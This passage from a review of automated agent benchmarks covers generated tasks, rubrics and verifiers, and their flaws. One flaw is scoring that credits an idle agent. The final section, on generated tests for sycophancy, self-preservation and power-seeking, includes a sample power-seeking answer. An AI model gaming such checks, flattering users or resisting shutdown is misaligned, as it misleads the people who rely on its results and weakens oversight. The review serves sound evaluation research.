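3. **Records and arguments.** It adds an existing reservation, R17, for 12 to 14 March at €148 a night, and a free room at Hotel Alfama for €132. The full calls are now to search Lisbon for those dates, cancel R17 and book Hotel Alfama.
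4. **Final state.** A program runs the three calls on a copy of the database. R17 is now cancelled, and there is a new reservation at Hotel Alfama for €264. The agent has to produce the same state.

Running the calls proves that this state can be reached, but not that it is the only one that satisfies the request. Suppose the database also has an available room at Hotel Graça for €139. That is cheaper than €148 too, so an agent that books it does what the traveller wanted but still fails the test.

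The generator could ask for "the cheapest hotel", which leaves one right answer but makes the request easier. It could remove Hotel Graça from the database, which makes the data less realistic. Or it could accept any reservation that meets the traveller's conditions, but then someone has to write a program that checks those conditions correctly.

Keren and colleagues try to catch such tasks with a verifier agent, Gemini 3 Flash. It receives the correct tool calls out of order and with some arguments hidden, and has to work out the rest by talking to the simulated user. If it reaches the required state, the task passes.

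The hints may let ambiguous tasks through. In the reported runs, the method hid 30% of a call's arguments, rounded up, so if the hotel agent's booking call takes a hotel and two dates, it hides one of the three. If it hides a date, the verifier can still read "Hotel Alfama" in the hint and book the right hotel, even though the request never identified it.

Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on 136 older airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, 17 of which had serious faults that other researchers later corrected. Every airline task that the verifier accepted was sound, as were 97% of the retail tasks it accepted. The retail figure implies that the verifier accepted two of the nine faulty retail tasks.

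These percentages look good because only one in eight of the test tasks was faulty. If half of a generator's first drafts were faulty, the same error rates would mean that about 13% of accepted tasks were faulty. That is a rough estimate from 17 cases, but it shows why a verifier's precision on human-written tasks may not hold for generated ones.

Once a task passes, Gemini 3 Pro makes it harder without changing the expected calls. In the first version of one airline task, the customer gives both reservation numbers and asks for a $50 certificate for a delay. In the harder version, the customer withholds the numbers, insists on paying with a card that is not on file, claims a higher membership level and demands $150, but the correct certificate is still $50.

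Generating scenarios from tool calls can also produce customers who behave oddly. In one retail task, the user asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident. The sampled sequence contained that call three times, so the generator made up a reason to repeat it. Varied tool calls therefore don't necessarily reflect varied customer needs.

The finished benchmark has 278 tasks and cost $725 to generate. Keren and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash scores 82–94% on the old tasks and 28–61% on the new ones, but the 28% counts only tasks that it solved in all three runs. The comparable range for single runs is 44–61%.

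Lower scores don't necessarily widen the gap between agents. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customer, the gap between the best and worst of six agents grew from 23 to 51 points on airline tasks, but shrank from 45 to 32 on retail tasks and from 55 to 45 on telecom tasks.

The ranking also depended on which model played the customer. On the new airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% and GPT-5.2 solved 49% when Gemini played the customer. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini solved 56% and GPT-5.2 solved 34%. On the old tasks, Gemini scored higher with either customer. Difficult customers make a test harder, but they also make the result depend more on the model that plays them.

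### Generating the environment together with its checks

Both of these routes require someone to describe the agent's tools first. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates the tools too, along with the tasks, data and scoring, from a typed request such as "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty". It is designed for assistants like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with services such as email and calendars.

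A parser first selects the simulated services that the task needs and splits the sentence into actions, objects and constraints. A generator then writes the request, builds any services that don't exist yet, fills the services with data and writes the checks. A validator confirms, among other things, that the weights add up to one, that no safety rule forbids an action the scoring requires, and that every action, object and constraint from the original sentence is present. Finally, a language model assesses whether the task is feasible, but no agent has to solve it.

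Li and colleagues score a run $\sigma$ as

$$R(\sigma) = \text{safety}(\sigma) \times \left(0.8 \cdot \text{completion}(\sigma) + 0.2 \cdot \text{robustness}(\sigma)\right)$$

Safety is 0 if the agent breaks a safety rule and 1 otherwise. Completion is the weighted sum of the task's checks. Robustness is the share of deliberately inserted service errors that the agent recovers from.

In one generated task, the agent must list the week's events, look up the external attendees, email each a reminder and report back. Checks for the right tool calls count for 40% of the completion score, keywords in the report count for 20%, and a judge decides the remaining 40%. Suppose the agent mentions everyone in its report but emails only one attendee. It still passes the tool-call check for email, which requires only one sent message. If the judge awards half marks, completion is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8.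 With full robustness, the run scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.84, though it would score zero if the agent deleted a calendar event.

The formula also gives points to an agent that does nothing. Robustness defaults to 1 if no errors occur, so an idle agent starts with 0.2. In a task about reviewing a team's work, it would earn another 0.08 because its empty report does not contain the word "deleted". Its total of 0.28 is more than half of Claude Opus 4.6's average score of 0.52. Robustness didn't distinguish working agents either, since every model and agent framework scored 100% on it.

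The system produced 1,040 environments in 18 hours for about $80. Li and colleagues report 100% validity, but this only means that the environments passed structural checks after the system had rewritten or discarded those that failed. A language model rated the generated tasks slightly above human-written ones for clarity (3.54 against 3.38 out of 5) and for the match between request and scoring (0.59 against 0.51 out of 1). The second comparison is unfair because the model could not read the scoring code of the human-written tasks.

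People inspected 52 runs in which the agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4, and found no good solution that the scoring had rejected. In 43 of the runs, the agent had used a wrong parameter name. Li and colleagues count this as the agent's mistake, which is fair only if the generated tool descriptions gave the right names. The inspectors read only low-scoring runs, so they could not have found an agent that scored well without doing the work.

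These tasks also may not rank models reliably. MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6% on the full set and 51.4% on a smaller set of 104 tasks, while its successor M2.7 scored 49.4% and 44.9%, so which model ranks higher depends on the set. Li and colleagues say that scores on the two sets differ by less than 2%, but these results, which are their own, contradict that.

### Searching for an agent's weak points

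A human tester who suspects a weakness will try a case, see what happens and adjust the next one. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) automates this. The system reads the agent's code, questions its developer and searches for papers and bug reports about similar agents. It then lists likely weaknesses, and the developer can correct the list.

For each weakness, the system holds three conversations with the agent, playing a different user each time. A judge rates each conversation from 1 to 10. The first has a difficulty of 5.5 on the same scale, and a formula sets the difficulty of the next:

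$$q_i = \text{clip}\left(d_i + 3\left(2\,\text{logistic}\left(\tfrac{s_i - 5.5}{2}\right) - 1\right),\ 1,\ 10\right)$$

$$d_{k+1} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-|s_i - 5.5|/3}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difficulty of conversation $i$, $s_i$ is the agent's score, and $q_i$ is the difficulty estimated from that result alone, kept between 1 and 10. The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a single result can move the difficulty by at most three points. The weights $w_i$ favour middling scores, on the grounds that a test that was far too easy or too hard for the agent gives little information.

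If the hotel agent scores 9 on the first conversation, the second has a difficulty of about 7.6. If it then scores 4, that score alone would give the third conversation a difficulty of 6.5. The weighted average of 7.6 and 6.5 sets it at 6.9.

These numbers are instructions to the model that writes the test, not measurements, so a conversation labelled 7.6 may not be harder than one labelled 5.5. The tests also have no required final state. Instead, a judge applies a rubric to the transcript. According to the method's main description, the judge is the same model that designed the conversation. Komoravolu and Mrini consider this necessary because the judge has to know what each test was for, but they acknowledge that it makes the evaluation partly circular.

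The system was compared with ten professional annotators on two agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. The system took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days, including scheduling. Five annotators criticised the travel planner's tone, which the system never tested.

Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that the system found more diverse and severe failures than the annotators did. This is doubtful for the travel planner, which coped well with four of the five kinds of problem that the system tested and no annotator had mentioned, scoring above 8 on each. The exception was unsafe or illegal requests, where it scored 5.8. The result for the article writer is more convincing, because the system found that it handled contradictory instructions badly (3.5), which no annotator had noticed.

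Reading the code and searching the literature seemed to matter. Without these steps, the system tested fewer kinds of problem, and the score it gave the article writer for remembering earlier instructions rose from 4.3 to 8.5. But each score is based on about three conversations, so much of that change could be due to which conversations the system happened to write.

### Building on data with known answers

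Existing datasets are another source of right answers, because people have often already labelled them. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness, which turns such data into new tests. BenchHarness writes questions about text, images and audio rather than tasks for agents, so it illustrates the approach but doesn't show how well it would work for a booking agent.

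A user might want to know whether a model can follow one speaker while others are talking. BenchHarness divides this ability into smaller skills, searches for datasets that could test each one, and examines samples before choosing. It then develops two or three ideas for each sample, writes a question with its answer and supporting evidence, and reviews the result. It may repair a faulty draft once before accepting or rejecting it.

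BenchHarness can use a model's mistakes on a test to write harder questions. It first checks whether the original questions and reference answers were sound. Then it compares the model's wrong answers with its right answers to similar questions, looks for the cause of the mistakes, and writes new questions based on that cause.

Xiong and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to build 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each. Reviewers checked every reference answer and found 59 of the 3,200 wrong, with each benchmark between 96% and 100% correct. The same model helped the reviewers, so they may have missed errors that it also missed. Two people also judged whether 50 questions from each benchmark matched their evidence and tested the intended skill, and nearly all passed.

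The new tests were harder than the datasets they were based on and produced larger gaps between models, even where scores on the original had almost reached the maximum. An error rate of 2% hardly matters for gaps that large, but if two models both score above 95%, the faulty questions could decide which ranks higher.

### Does filtering by solvers distort difficulty?

A generator that keeps only tasks that current models can solve will tend to lose its hardest ones. In the test on older τ²-bench tasks, Keren and colleagues' verifier rejected 25% of the sound airline tasks and 17% of the sound retail tasks. These were probably mostly the harder tasks, which would make the finished set easier than the one the generator wrote. The same happens during hardening, because when the verifier rejects a hardened task, the method tries a milder version and eventually goes back to the original.

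The hints reduce this problem. A verifier that already has most of the solution can confirm tasks it could not solve alone, and Gemini 3 Flash failed many of the accepted tasks when it worked without hints. But with more hints, the verifier also accepts more tasks that are ambiguous.

Keeping only the tasks that models fail raises the share of faulty tasks, because faulty tasks are among the hardest to pass. Suppose that five of 100 generated tasks have a wrong expected outcome, and that an agent solves 80% of the sound tasks but fails all the faulty ones. Keeping only the tasks it fails leaves 19 sound tasks and five faulty ones, so the share of faulty tasks rises from 5% to 21%.

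Such a filter also makes the test depend on the models used for filtering. One of the benchmarks Zhu and colleagues generated had a related problem, ranking the models available during its construction fairly well but new models badly. Keren and colleagues tried their method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, and hardened the tasks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

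| Agent | Original AppWorld tasks (24) | Generated tasks before hardening (50) | Generated tasks after hardening (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not a target, moved ahead of Claude after hardening, but a difference of two tasks in a single run does not prove bias against the targets. It is much clearer that the generated tasks separate the agents less well than the original ones. DeepSeek-3.1 solved fewer than half as many of the original tasks as Claude, but almost the same share of the generated ones. Hardening lowered every score by at least 24 points, but the four agents were still within 10 points of one another.

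Human review can reduce both kinds of error if it focuses on the tasks that a filter would otherwise keep or delete automatically. Keren and colleagues read all 15 of the τ²-bench-style tasks that no agent had solved and found them sound, so the tasks could stay in the test. Deleting them automatically would have removed the hardest tasks, while keeping them unread would have risked blaming agents for the generator's mistakes. A similar review of the tasks that the verifier rejects would show how many difficult but sound ones it removes.

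## How are metrics, rubrics and checking programs generated?

Once a scenario has an expected outcome, the generator still needs a rule for scoring the agent's run. One prompt to a language model produces a plausible list of criteria, but finding out which ones are good takes more work. Researchers have tested criteria on sample answers, fitted them to human ratings, and run them on attempts already known to be right or wrong.

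### Forms of scoring rule

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions on a scale, and an atomic rubric is a list of statements that are each either true or false. A generator can also fit a formula that combines several metrics, or write a program that needs no judge.

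| Form | In the hotel example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | "The traveller agreed to the total price before the charge" | Gives no credit for degrees of quality |
| Graded dimensions | Clarity of the agent's messages, from 1 to 5 | The judge has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4 |
| Learned combination | A weighted mix of clarity, speed and price, fitted to travellers' ratings | Needs ratings, and may fit patterns that are due to chance |
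| Program | A query for one reservation in Lisbon, 12 to 14 March, at no more than €150 a night | Covers only what the database or trace records in a fixed form |

The criteria can come from the agent's instructions, from examples of good and bad runs, or from outside knowledge such as laws and professional standards. The consent rule comes from the hotel agent's instructions. But if nobody wrote a rule against booking the same room twice, the generator may need past runs to discover that the agent sometimes does this.

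### What a weighted sum hides

Most rubrics reduce their criteria to one number with a weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the run meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the generated rubric for the hotel agent gives a weight of 3 to the right reservation, 2 to an accurate closing message and 1 to the traveller's consent. The agent that charges the card before asking fails only the last criterion, so it scores (3 + 2)/6 ≈ 0.83. A gate on unauthorised charges, which works like a critical check in AgentPex, would reduce the score to 0.

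A plain average lets good work on one criterion make up for a failure on another, even if the user would not accept that trade-off. It also gives very different runs the same score. With these weights, an agent that books the right room without consent and then misreports the price scores 0.5, the same as an agent that gets consent and reports accurately but books the wrong dates.

Graded dimensions have the same problem. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, the documentation for a feature of its Foundry platform, includes a rubric for a restaurant-booking agent. A judge scores six dimensions from 1 to 5, and the platform divides the weighted average by 5. Scores of 0.5 or more pass by default. Enforcing the restaurant's policy has a weight of 5 out of a total of 31, so an agent that gets 1 for policy and 5 for everything else passes with a score of 0.87.

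In Microsoft's example of a failed run, the agent books a table for 12 although the limit is eight, and scores 0.35. The judge attributes this to low marks for policy, tool use and general quality, but with full marks on the other three dimensions the score would have been 0.59, which is a pass. The run fails because the judge also marked down those three, which include the clarity of the agent's messages. Scoring dimensions separately is supposed to keep one fault from lowering the scores on other dimensions, but without that effect this run would have wrongly passed.

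A gate would be more dependable, but someone has to decide which rules need one. Foundry's generator gives exactly one criterion a weight of 8 to 10 and the others 1 to 6. If finding the right room gets the top weight, consent can get at most 6 unless the developer changes the weights.

### Testing criteria on sample answers

An early system, AgentEval, divided this work between agents. In *Towards better Human-Agent Alignment* (Arabzadeh, Kiseleva et al., 2024), a critic agent proposed criteria from a task description and examples of successful and failed solutions, and a quantifier agent scored solutions on each criterion. A few months later, *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications* (Arabzadeh, Huo et al., 2024) added a verifier agent to remove bad criteria.

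For competition maths problems, the critic proposed clarity, efficiency, error analysis and completeness, each on a scale from 0 to 2. It described completeness as "quality of code in terms of efficiency and elegance", which has nothing to do with completeness and overlaps with the efficiency criterion. Over 50 runs, the critic also proposed the same criterion under different names, such as "time taken" and "time to completion". If both went into a weighted sum, speed would count twice.

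The verifier agent checks whether a criterion's scores stay stable when the quantifier repeats the scoring, and whether the quantifier can tell deliberately altered solutions from the originals. These checks catch noisy or insensitive criteria, but they can't show that a criterion is described wrongly or that an important one is missing. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones on most criteria. That is reassuring, but correctness was already known from the answer key, and the researchers had no evidence that readers would find solutions with high clarity scores clear.

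Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, test criteria more thoroughly, though on single answers to prompts rather than on agents. Their system needs sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. They used five from GPT-5.1, which also wrote the rubrics, and three from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The system then works in three stages:

1. **Select.** The generator drafts five rubrics. A judge applies every criterion to the sample answers, and the system keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the two models.
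2. **Add.** The generator takes useful criteria from the other drafts and adds any requirement of the prompt that the rubric lacks. It then writes deliberately bad answers, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists their defects. It also writes an answer intended to meet every criterion, and the reviewer looks for what is still missing. The generator turns these findings into new criteria.
3. **Prune.** The system deletes criteria that favour the weak model, along with those that an evasive or poor answer could satisfy.

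For the hotel agent, the generator could write a run that meets all three criteria in the original rubric. The reviewer might notice that this run also cancels the traveller's other booking, which none of the criteria forbids.

Tkachenko and colleagues used each rubric to rank answers from eight other models, then compared that ranking with the one from an expert-written rubric. The table gives the average rank correlation across four benchmarks in the first round. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

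| After this step | Correlation with expert rubrics | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Choosing the best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Adding criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Adding missing requirements from the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Adding defects found in deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Adding omissions found in seemingly complete answers | 0.395 | 31.0 |
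| Pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Giving the reviewer a concrete bad answer to criticise produced the largest gain, while drafting five rubrics and choosing among them hardly helped. A second round of adding and pruning raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. On a separate set of difficult answer pairs, Rubricon agreed with human preferences 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An unstructured coding agent reached 59.3%, so Rubricon's elaborate procedure had no clear advantage there. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

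Using a strong and a weak model as a yardstick also has a cost. Rubricon calculates an "edge" for each criterion $c$:

$$e(c) = p_{\text{strong}}(c) - p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

where $p$ is the criterion's pass rate for each model's answers. It deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better. But suppose the stronger model gets consent in 60% of its hotel runs and a more cautious weaker model gets it in 80%. The consent criterion then has an edge of −0.20, and Rubricon would delete it. This is a realistic worry, because on τ-bench's retail tasks, Cao and colleagues found that the model with more successful outcomes had fewer left after they checked its procedure.

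### Fitting metrics to human ratings

Ratings from users can show which criteria matter to them, even when the ratings are only thumbs up or down. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe a system that turns a small set of ratings into a scoring formula:

1. **Generate.** A language model writes 17 judge-based metrics. Ten have a single criterion, five have a full rubric, and the other two use examples or an optimised prompt.
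2. **Retrieve.** The system adds these to a bank of 48 published metrics and selects the 30 that best fit a description of the task.
3. **Regress.** It scores the rated outputs with all 30, keeps the five most predictive metrics and fits a weight for each.
4. **Report.** It lists the metrics, their weights and their correlations with the ratings.

Ordinary regression would struggle with 30 overlapping metrics and a few dozen ratings. The system uses partial least squares instead, which looks for the weights $w$ that make the combined score vary most closely with the ratings:

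$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw,\, y)^2$$

The matrix $X$ holds the standardised metric scores and $y$ holds the ratings. With a single component, as here, each metric's weight is proportional to its covariance with the ratings, ignoring the other metrics. This works well with little data, but if the generator writes two near-copies of a good metric, both get a large weight.

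Performance stopped improving after about 80 rated examples on the three datasets large enough to test this. The system excludes the published metrics by default when there are fewer than 80 rated examples, because some metrics will match a small set of ratings by chance.

Ryan and colleagues compared the resulting scores with ratings that the system had not used. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the scores and ratings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The single judge in the table received only the instructions given to the human raters.

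| Task | Single judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Single judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel planning | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

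Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.382 means that the metric put about 69% of pairs in the same order as people did, and 0.145 means about 57%. Ryan and colleagues say that AutoMetrics beat every alternative on all five tasks, but this is true only with Qwen. With GPT-4o-mini, the travel-planning metric was no better than chance. That task had only 37 examples for fitting the formula, so the fit could easily be unlucky. The fitted metrics also got worse when a different model ran them, so changing the judge requires refitting the formula.

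In another test, a model made outputs worse on purpose. On the three reported tasks, the metrics gave the damaged version a lower score in 81% to 98% of cases, where chance would give 50%. A real agent's mistakes may be harder to spot than deliberate damage.

In one test that involved an agent, Ryan and colleagues ran an airline agent eight times on each of 25 τ-bench tasks and used the benchmark's own scores as ratings. They later used the fitted metrics to improve the agent. The system chose five metrics and then discarded two because their weights were negative, although the generator had written them to rise with quality. The researchers warn that metrics fitted to so few different tasks may pick up quirks of the data.

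Ratings also limit what the formula can learn. A traveller who gets a cheap room may give a thumbs up without noticing that the agent charged the card too early. If most travellers do this, the formula will give little weight to a consent metric, even though the company considers consent essential.

### Writing a program that checks the result

A generated program can avoid the judge altogether. For the Lisbon booking, it might look like this:

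```python
def judge(messages, db_before, db_after):
    new = [r for r in db_after["reservations"]
           if r not in db_before["reservations"]]
    return (len(new) == 1
            and new[0]["city"] == "Lisbon"
            and new[0]["dates"] == ["03-12", "03-14"]
            and new[0]["price_per_night"] <= 150)
```

The program correctly accepts any hotel that fits. But it never reads the messages, so it also passes the agent that charged the card before asking.

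Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, study how to generate such verifiers for agent tasks. Veritas gives a coding agent the task description and the starting environment, but no correct solution and no attempt to look at. It has four stages:

1. **Package.** It collects the task materials and specifies what the verifier will receive. On τ²-bench, the verifier gets the messages and the database before and after the run.
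2. **Generate.** The coding agent explores the environment and writes the verifier.
3. **Probe.** An automatic check runs or loads the verifier. If it crashes, or if it accepts an attempt known to be wrong, the coding agent gets one chance to rewrite it.
4. **Deliver.** Veritas hands over the file, and separate software uses it to score attempts.

The coding agent also gets three kinds of help. The first is a list of the evidence that the verifier will have, along with an instruction to trust the database over the conversation. In one banking task, the agent being tested asked for the customer's date of birth but never recorded an identity check. A verifier that the same coding agent wrote without this help found the date in the conversation and passed the run, while the Veritas verifier looked for the record and correctly failed it.

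There is also a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines. It helped on a task where a silver member in basic economy was entitled to one free bag. Without the library, Claude Code looked at existing reservations, saw that nobody in basic economy had a bag, and wrote a verifier that required zero bags. With the library, it found a rule that silver members get two bags in ordinary economy and correctly guessed that basic economy allows one fewer. In practice, an airline could give the generator its baggage policy so that it wouldn't have to guess.

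Finally, the coding agent is given nine short principles for writing the verifier. For example, an attempt that does nothing must fail, and a correct attempt must pass even if it differs from what the author expected. Each check should be as loose as possible while still separating correct attempts from incorrect ones.

### Measuring false passes and false failures

Zhang and colleagues tested the verifiers on attempts whose correct verdicts they knew. For the hotel task, a similar set might contain a successful run, the same run without the booking call, and an empty run. Accepting either of the last two would be a false pass, and rejecting the successful run would be a false failure.

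The known verdicts came from each benchmark's official verifier, so the researchers first checked it. They built correct and slightly wrong solutions for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. On 33 tasks, the official verifier accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a wrong detail. The researchers excluded these tasks and another 24 with the flaw described earlier for τ-bench, where an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison.

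They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which the two verifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes an attempt. Suppose there are 30 good attempts and 60 bad ones. A verifier that rejects everything is right 67% of the time but has a κ of 0. A verifier that accepts 24 of the good attempts and rejects 57 of the bad ones is right 90% of the time and has a κ of 0.77.

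If a generated verifier is missing or fails to run, the researchers count its verdicts as wrong. The table compares Veritas with the best of seven general coding assistants on each benchmark. All of them used GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best general assistant | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline and banking) | 58 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
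| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 39 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas scores highest on all four benchmarks, but by small margins. Two runs of Claude Code with the same settings on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, more than Veritas's lead over it there. Zhang and colleagues also developed their method on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, so the other two benchmarks are a fairer test. Among other models, Veritas did better than the vendors' own coding assistants with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but worse with GPT-5.6 Sol on all three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

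The evidence that the writing principles matter is clearer. Removing them but keeping the list of evidence and the rule library lowered κ on τ²-bench from 0.787 to 0.250. The same coding agent scored 0.563 with none of the three. With more rules to draw on and no warning against strictness, the agent wrote extra checks that rejected good runs.

Strictness was also the main problem on Terminal-Bench. Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. These verifiers might still rank agents correctly, but their scores would badly understate how well the agents perform.

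The generated software tests in TestSuiteBench had the opposite problem, with few false failures but many missed faults. Much of the difference is probably due to how hard the errors were to detect. The faults in TestSuiteBench were subtle, while many of the wrong attempts on Terminal-Bench did nothing or left files empty or cut short. TestSuiteBench also had detailed specifications, so the test writer rarely had to guess the right answer.

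When a generator has to guess the correct answer, its verifier can reject correct solutions. This happened on a Terminal-Bench task that asks the agent to predict which positions in six protein sequences have a certain feature. Only one answer is correct. Two vendors' coding assistants wrote verifiers that contained their own predictions, which were wrong, so the verifiers rejected the correct solution. Veritas's verifiers checked only the format and whether the chosen positions held the right amino acid. They accepted the correct solution, but they would also accept a wrong one that passed both checks. The test included no wrong attempts of that kind, so the perfect result of Veritas's verifiers on this task is weak evidence that they avoid false passes.

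### What commercial tools generate

Foundry can generate a rubric from an agent's instructions, its description or reference documents. A developer can add traces of real use, but Foundry can't generate a rubric from traces alone. The developer can then edit the criteria, weights and pass mark. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) presented a wider set of rubric evaluators for quality, safety and individual tasks, which draw on application specifications, safety policies and human annotations of traces. Microsoft's *Turn Human Feedback into a Reusable Quality Bar for AI Agents* (2026) announced a preview feature that adds human review to evaluation.

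Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, from July 2026, describes "adaptive rubrics", which are generated separately for each test case. The generator reads the case, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the agent's tools, then writes a set of pass/fail tests. A judge applies these tests to the trace and explains each verdict. Developers can steer the generator with written guidelines and reuse the rubrics with other agents. The platform can also generate the test cases and simulate the user and the tools.

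Google Cloud's *Evaluation overview* says its service writes an adaptive rubric from each prompt before the model answers. It recommends a fixed rubric when every prompt needs the same criteria. For an agent that handles hotel requests, an adaptive rubric can name the right city and dates for each request, which a fixed one cannot. But because the criteria differ, 80% on one request may not mean the same as 80% on another. To compare two versions of the agent, the developer should reuse the rubrics from the first test in the second.

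### Choosing between a program and a judge

A checking program takes little compute and gives the same result each time it scores the same output, but it checks only what its author thought of. Zhang and colleagues found that an official verifier for a data-processing task compares five totals and gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer".

A judge with a rubric can assess tone, consent or the quality of an explanation, but its verdicts are less stable. Zhang and colleagues tested the model judge used by MCP-Atlas, a 500-task benchmark of tool use. When they submitted the same answer twice, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, a tolerance that a program could apply without error, yet on 100 tasks the judge rejected numbers that were 4% off.

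Averaging repeated judgments can reduce some of this noise, but rerunning a faulty program won't correct its error. The verifier that required zero bags would reject the correct booking every time, though anyone who knows the baggage policy could find the mistake by reading one line of code.

An evaluation can use both a program and a judge. For the hotel agent, a program should check the city, dates and price in the database. It can also find where in the trace the agent called the book tool and pass only the earlier messages to a judge. The judge then decides only whether the traveller had agreed to the hotel and the total price. If the judge answers "no", the whole score should be zero.

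## How are tests for unwanted behaviour generated?

A generator starts from a description of an unwanted tendency, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or self-preservation (resisting shutdown or replacement). It writes situations that might bring the tendency out, and a judge scores how strongly the model showed it.

Unlike a booking task, a test for unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy has no single correct answer to compare with. If a traveller wrongly insists that he can cancel his Lisbon hotel for free, the hotel agent could correct him in many acceptable ways, and querying the reservations table will not show whether it gave in to please him. Nobody knows the agent's true rate of sycophancy either, so the measured rate cannot be checked against it.

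The behaviour may also be rare. Skapars and Manino (2026) point out in *BLOOM-WILT* that a deployed model has far more conversations than any test can simulate. If a model shows no sycophancy in 300 test conversations, its true rate in such conversations could still be about 1%, or 10,000 cases in every million. Generators therefore write situations meant to provoke the behaviour. This makes it easier to find, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter it.

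In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had language models write multiple-choice questions that test for unwanted behaviour. Their dataset on risks from advanced AI has 24,500 questions, about a third of them written by people. One question asks whether the model will ever be able to check its own code without human review, and the power-seeking answer is "Of course, let's start doing that today". Two years later, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* compared the human-written questions with the model-written ones. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so the two sets can't both be good measures of the same tendency. A model that graded the questions for quality gave the human-written set a lower average score, so that set isn't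 obviously better.

### How Bloom works

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, replaces the multiple-choice question with a whole conversation. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts. It writes an account of how the behaviour shows itself and why it matters.
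2. **Ideation.** The model writes scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), any tools, and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls, adapting to what the target does. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
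4. **Judgment.** A judge reads the transcript and scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. A second judge then writes a report on the whole set.

Bloom starts from a seed, a configuration file that contains a description of the behaviour, any examples, the choice of model for each stage, the conversation length and other settings. With a diversity setting of 0.2, for example, 50 tests consist of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, even from the same seed, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the seed with every result.

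The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more:

$$\text{elicitation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge 7]$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $s_i$ is the behaviour score of run $i$. For the hotel agent, the seed could describe the behaviour as agreeing with a traveller's false claim about a booking. The judge might give a 9 to a run where the agent promises a refund that the hotel's terms rule out, and a 3 to one where it states the terms but apologises for them at length. If 11 of 50 runs score 7 or above, the elicitation rate is 22%.

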